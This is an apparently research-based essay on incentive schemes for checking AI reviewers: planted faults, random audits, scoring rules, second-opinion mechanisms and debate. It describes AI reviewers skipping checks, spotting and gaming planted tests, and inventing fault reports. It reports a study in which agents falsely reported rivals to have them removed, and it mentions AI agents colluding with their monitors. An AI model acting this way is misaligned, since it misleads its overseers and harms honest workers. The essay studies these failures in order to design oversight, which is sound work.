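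Planted faults also give the payer known answers to score against, but they can mislead the payer about real ones. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the answer key listed only the planted errors, so a correct report of a defect that was already there counted as a false positive. A payer that scored this way would penalise reviewers for finding real faults.

To avoid this, the payer can investigate every reported fault that it didn't plant and treat accepted items as sound. In the 20% example, the payer would have to investigate only 20 reports per 1,000 real items if the reviewer were perfect. A lazy reviewer would earn a little for accepting real faults, but K would only have to rise from $2.50 to about $2.55.

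### Faults that reviewers can recognise

A planted fault encourages checking only if the reviewer can't spot it at a glance. If half of the 225 planted faults are that obvious, the reviewer can reject them immediately. Only 12% of the remaining items are then faulty, so K must rise to $4.20. If all the planted faults are obvious, the fault rate among the remaining items falls back to 2% and K returns to $25.

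Reviewers can also recognize a planted item by its source. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) discusses planted mistakes in systems that process blockchain transactions and rely on outside validators to challenge errors. If only a few known participants make deliberate mistakes, validators may check only their work. The payer should therefore send planted and real items through the same channel in the same format. *VeriLLM* (2025), a scheme for verifying AI computations, uses identical interfaces and data formats for tests and live work so that workers can't make an effort only on the tests.

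The planted faults also have to resemble the ones the payer cares about. EngTrace planted 60 one-digit slips and 60 conceptual errors in otherwise clean answers, and counted a fault as caught only if the judge flagged the altered step but not the original. This prevents a judge that flags everything from scoring well. But a reviewer paid for finding wrong digits may learn to check arithmetic and ignore conceptual errors, so the payer has to keep varying the faults.

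### Correcting verdicts for the real fault rate

A reviewer that is used to 20% of items being faulty will give probabilities that are too high for real items. The payer can correct a probability by converting it to odds and multiplying by

(0.02 / 0.98) / (0.20 / 0.80) = 0.082.

| Reviewer's probability of a fault | Corrected probability for a real item |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2% |
| 50% | 8% |
| 90% | 42% |
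| 99% | 89% |

The correction assumes that planted faults are as easy to detect as real ones. If planted faults are easier to detect, the reviewer's doubts about real items deserve more weight than the table gives them.

A plain "reject" needs the same care, because many rejections can be wrong when few programs are faulty. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) calculates that, with its fullest prompt, 12.1% of rejections would be of correct code if 30% of programs were faulty, and 34.7% if 10% were. By the same arithmetic, about three-quarters would be wrong if 2% were faulty. Asking again corrects few of these mistakes. Of 167 wrong rejections that the study sampled twice, only 28 became acceptances.

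A payer can estimate how many items are faulty by correcting for the AI judge's errors, though this doesn't identify which ones are faulty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates a judge's error rates from a sample that people have labelled. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of sound items and 30% of faulty ones. If it accepts 84% of a batch, the sound share is (0.84 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 90%. *Beyond Consensus* used a related correction and kept its largest error to 1.2%.

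### Random audits

The payer can also audit a random sample of verdicts and penalise a reviewer that it catches being lazy. Checking is worthwhile if

audit rate × chance of catching a lazy report × penalty > cost of checking.

If the stake is $20, the catch rate is 50% and a check costs 50 cents, the payer must audit 5% of items, because 0.05 × 0.50 × $20 = $0.50.

The 50% catch rate is hard to reach if the payer audits by rechecking items, because the audit finds nothing wrong when a lazy reviewer has accepted a sound item. If 2% of items are faulty, an audit catches a lazy acceptance at most 2% of the time, so a $20 penalty costs the reviewer at most 40 cents on average per lazy acceptance, even if the payer audits everything. To reach 50%, half of the audited items must be faulty. The payer could achieve that by planting faults in about 2.5% of all items.

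Paying reviewers for each real fault they find doesn't ensure that they check, because successful checking discourages cheating and leaves them with nothing to find. Blockchain researchers call this the verifier's dilemma. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) proves that when cheating is rare enough and rewards are limited, a verifier does best by reporting "Success" without checking. *It Takes Two* (2024) notes that a small fraction of participants would still behave dishonestly under *opML*, a scheme for running AI models on a blockchain, and proposes peer prediction as a remedy.

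*opML* (2024) proposes planting wrong results to keep validators checking, and proves that they will always check results when the chance of a test times the penalty exceeds the cost of checking. It calls the added cost of $0.002 per request very low, although that is twice the cost of the computation in its example. *Looking for Attention* (2025) aims each test at a particular validator, so no validator can leave the checking to others.

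These conditions assume that a careful reviewer never misses a planted fault. If one misses 45% of them, as Opus did with wrong patches at high effort, careful work avoids only 55% of the penalties. With a $20 stake, the payer must then plant faults in 4.5% of items, and a careful reviewer loses an average of 41 cents per item to penalties. The payer has to add those 41 cents to its fee, or honest operators will leave.

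An audit could look for evidence that the reviewer did the work. The paper on rollups suggests hiding rewards that only a proper search would find, so that reviewers earn something for checking even when nothing is wrong. With code, the payer could ask for the program's output on an unusual input. A lazy reviewer would then have to run the program, but it could still do so without thinking about the code.

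### When audits accuse honest workers

*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026), which analyses how false accusations affect an audit scheme, proposes a market that pays strangers to run AI models on their own computers. A worker might secretly run a smaller model to save money. A random number published after the worker delivers selects which jobs to audit. The market holds payments for a set period, such as seven days, and a worker caught cheating forfeits everything it is owed, so even an operator with no savings can have something to lose. For example, a reviewer that earns $1 an item has $20 at stake once 20 payments are pending.

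The audit must satisfy two conditions. To deter cheating, the audit rate times the detection rate times the stake must be at least what a cheat saves. To keep honest workers, the audit rate times the false-flag rate times the stake must not exceed what they are willing to lose. Combining these gives

false-flag rate / detection rate ≤ tolerable loss / saving from cheating.

Raising the audit rate or the stake can't make up for an unreliable audit, because either change increases the expected penalties for honest workers and cheaters by the same proportion. If cheating can save a worker the equivalent of their whole payment, honest workers will tolerate losing 1% of theirs, and audits detect 90% of cheating, then audits can wrongly flag at most 0.9% of honest work. With a false-flag rate of 1%, no audit rate can both deter cheating and keep honest workers' losses within that limit.

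Rerunning the same model and comparing its output might be accurate enough to deter cheating without costing honest workers much. AI judgement of code is far less accurate. Shen and colleagues' reviewers had a detection rate of 41% and a false-flag rate of 9%. At those rates, deterring cheating would cost honest workers at least a fifth of their income. Lin and Zhang suggest letting the audit return no verdict when the evidence is unclear and letting workers appeal to a person.

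### When reviewers make false accusations

If the payer rewards reviewers for finding faults, it also has to ensure they don't profit from inventing them. The software project curl paid outsiders to report security flaws until AI-generated submissions pushed the share of reports it could confirm below 5%. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), curl then closed the programme permanently.

Requiring a deposit with each report can discourage reviewers from inventing flaws. Suppose a confirmed flaw earns $500 and an invented one has a 1% chance of fooling the payer. Each invention is worth $5 on average, so a reviewer that can produce them for a few cents each will submit thousands. A deposit of slightly more than $5, which the payer returns only if it confirms the flaw, makes inventions unprofitable. An honest reviewer that is right 80% of the time forfeits an average of only about $1 in deposits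 per report.

AI agents can also use false reports to eliminate competitors. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated competing AI agents that could report one another for breaking rules. Half the agents were models that Ye and Steinhardt had trained on bad advice and insecure code. Under a simple system that removed any agent as soon as another reported it, these models falsely reported their rivals, although nobody had trained them to do that. In two of the three environments, the system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In the third, where agents shared a fishing lake, the same models' reports were mostly accurate, perhaps because removing agents that overfished protected their own catch.

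The best alternative gave each agent a reliability score, with penalties that grew for repeated false reports. It removed half as many good agents while removing bad ones at the same rate. A payer could keep a similar score for each reviewer, based on how many of its reported faults turn out to be real.

### Buying a correct answer with a scoring rule

For some questions, the payer can reward a correct answer without already knowing it or auditing the work. *Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) considers a weak computer that buys an answer from a much stronger one. In the main example, the question is how many combinations of yes/no inputs make a logical formula true. Testing one combination is easy, but the number of combinations doubles with each added input.

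Suppose the formula has 10 inputs, so there are 1,024 combinations, and 256 of them work. The payment has three steps:

1. The strong computer reports a count.
2. The weak computer picks one combination at random and tests it.
3. The weak computer treats the reported share as a forecast of that test and pays K(1 − squared error).

With K at $2, the strong computer expects to earn $1.625 if it reports 256, a share of 0.25, and $1.50 if it reports 512. Because the quadratic score is proper, reporting the true count always gives the highest expected payment. A payer could use the same method for code by asking what share of 10,000 test inputs make a program fail, then running the program on one of them chosen at random.

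The difficulty is that small errors barely reduce the expected payment. Reporting 257 instead of 256 reduces it by about two millionths of a dollar. If a program fails on 3% of inputs and a lazy reviewer guesses 2%, the reviewer's expected loss is 0.0001K. Running 50 cents' worth of tests would be better than making that guess only if K exceeded $5,000.

Later work therefore focuses on the reward gap, the amount of payment lost by giving a wrong answer. In *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees*, Chen, McCauley and Singh (2018) point out that an honest computer may earn only a fraction of a cent more than a dishonest one, and that the payment has to cover its computing costs. They design protocols in which a wrong answer reduces the computer's payment by a larger share of the payer's budget.

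Suppose a wrong answer loses a tenth of the budget. A 50-cent computation is then worthwhile if the budget is above $5 when a guess would always be wrong, or above $10 when a guess would be right half the time. If the question is whether an item is faulty and "no" is right 98% of the time, the budget must exceed $250. So even a protocol with a large reward gap needs planted faults when real ones are rare.

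In the counting example, a computer that always reports one half earns $1.50 a question without counting anything. If it can guess on two questions in the time it takes to count for one, it earns more by guessing, and raising K doesn't help. To prevent this, the payer has to limit the number of questions or use a protocol built for repeated use.

The methods are becoming more practical. Campanelli, Ganesh and Gennaro present a version in *How to Make Rational Arguments Practical and Extractable* for a broad class of ordinary computations that can run on common hardware. The strong computer needs no deposit, which suits anonymous operators. But Campanelli and Datta report in *Fiat-Shamir Goes Rational* that every non-trivial method still needs several rounds of messages, and that a standard technique for removing those rounds made two leading protocols insecure. All these methods also require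 an exact definition of the right answer, so they are better suited to counting how many tests a program fails than to judging whether the program is good.

### Paying for a second opinion

A reviewer can be accurate and still leave out the fact that matters. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) studies how to reward a report that includes everything relevant to a decision and nothing else. In the paper's example, the payer must decide whether to replace its old software.

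| Outcome | Value to the payer | Chance with old software | Chance with new software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

The average value is 7.60 for the old software and 7.45 for the new, so the payer should keep the old. If the reviewer reports only the chances of success and failure, and the payer values each at the midpoint of its two outcomes, the averages become 7.40 and 7.75, and the payer wrongly switches. Having the reviewer report minor and major failures separately is enough to correct the decision.

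Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can reliably get the right level of detail from a single reviewer. The simplest report is sometimes best, so the rule would have to give it the highest score. But then the reviewer could submit it every time, and the payer wouldn't know what was missing.

Their solution is to let a second reviewer add detail. Each report gets a simplicity score between 0 and 1, and the first reviewer receives

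2 × (simplicity of first report) − (simplicity of second report),

minus 4 if the added detail changes the payer's decision. The second reviewer receives the opposite amount. Suppose a report with two outcomes scores 0.6 for simplicity and one with three scores 0.4. If the first reviewer reports only success and failure, the second can split the failures and change the decision, leaving the first with −3.2. If the first reviewer separates the failures itself and the second adds nothing, the first earns 0.4. It therefore does best to include the detail from the start.

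Hudson and colleagues tested the idea on code. A model saw two solutions to a programming problem and chose tests to help a weaker model, which couldn't see the code, pick the better one. When asked for tests, Claude Opus 5 supplied nearly 14 on average. Firm requests for brevity cut that to just under two, but the weaker model then chose less accurately. Telling Claude to act as if it were being scored by the mechanism gave better combinations of brevity and accuracy than ordinary prompts. The test had no second reviewer, so this instruction probably helped by making the task clearer.

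They also used a version of the mechanism as a training reward for eight open models. Six learned to supply fewer tests, which made their reports shorter, but the judge's accuracy changed little for most of them.

The theory assumes that both reviewers already know the same facts and that learning them takes no effort. If looking for omissions takes effort, the verifier's dilemma returns. When the mechanism works, the first reviewer's report is complete, so the second reviewer finds nothing and has no reason to keep looking. The payer could give the second reviewer a reason to look by occasionally removing an important detail from the first report.

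### Debate

Debate gives a second model a more direct reason to find errors. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives an example in which one model writes a large change to a program and another looks for flaws in it. The reviewer might claim that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder then traces the function step by step, and the reviewer challenges a single step. A judge who couldn't assess the whole program may be able to settle that disagreement. If the developer rewards whichever model wins, the reviewer gains by finding a real fault and loses by inventing one that the coder can disprove.

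This works only if finding the fault doesn't take too much computation. A dishonest debater may be able to split a false claim into so many smaller claims that finding the mistake takes far more computation than making the argument did. The paper's protocol lets an honest debater win with about as much computation as its opponent uses, as long as the main claim isn't too sensitive to small errors in the smaller ones.

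Even a comparable amount of computation can be too expensive for an outside reviewer. If a review costs $2 and 2% of programs are faulty, the prize for exposing a fault must exceed $100. Planting faults until 20% of programs are faulty lowers that threshold to $10. A reviewer in training doesn't pay for its computation, so it can't save money by skipping reviews. But as the coder improves, the reviewer sees fewer faults and gets less practice at finding them. Planting faults would give it more practice.

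Telling models to oppose each other doesn't stop them from making the same mistake. *Refute-or-Promote* reports that more than 80 agents, including some assigned to attack the claim, unanimously endorsed a nonexistent security flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. According to the paper, a single practical test, rather than better adversarial instructions, exposed the error. When a test is available, the payer should let its result decide the reward.

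The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that funds research in this area, treats much of the theory as unsettled. In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, AISI asks under what assumptions debate fails when models choose strategically what to reveal, and whether other ways of modelling limited reasoning would change the predicted outcome. It also asks how to stop AI agents from colluding with the systems that monitor them, and how independent two models must be for one to check the other. The document's list of problems doesn't include how to pay for checking when real faults are rare.
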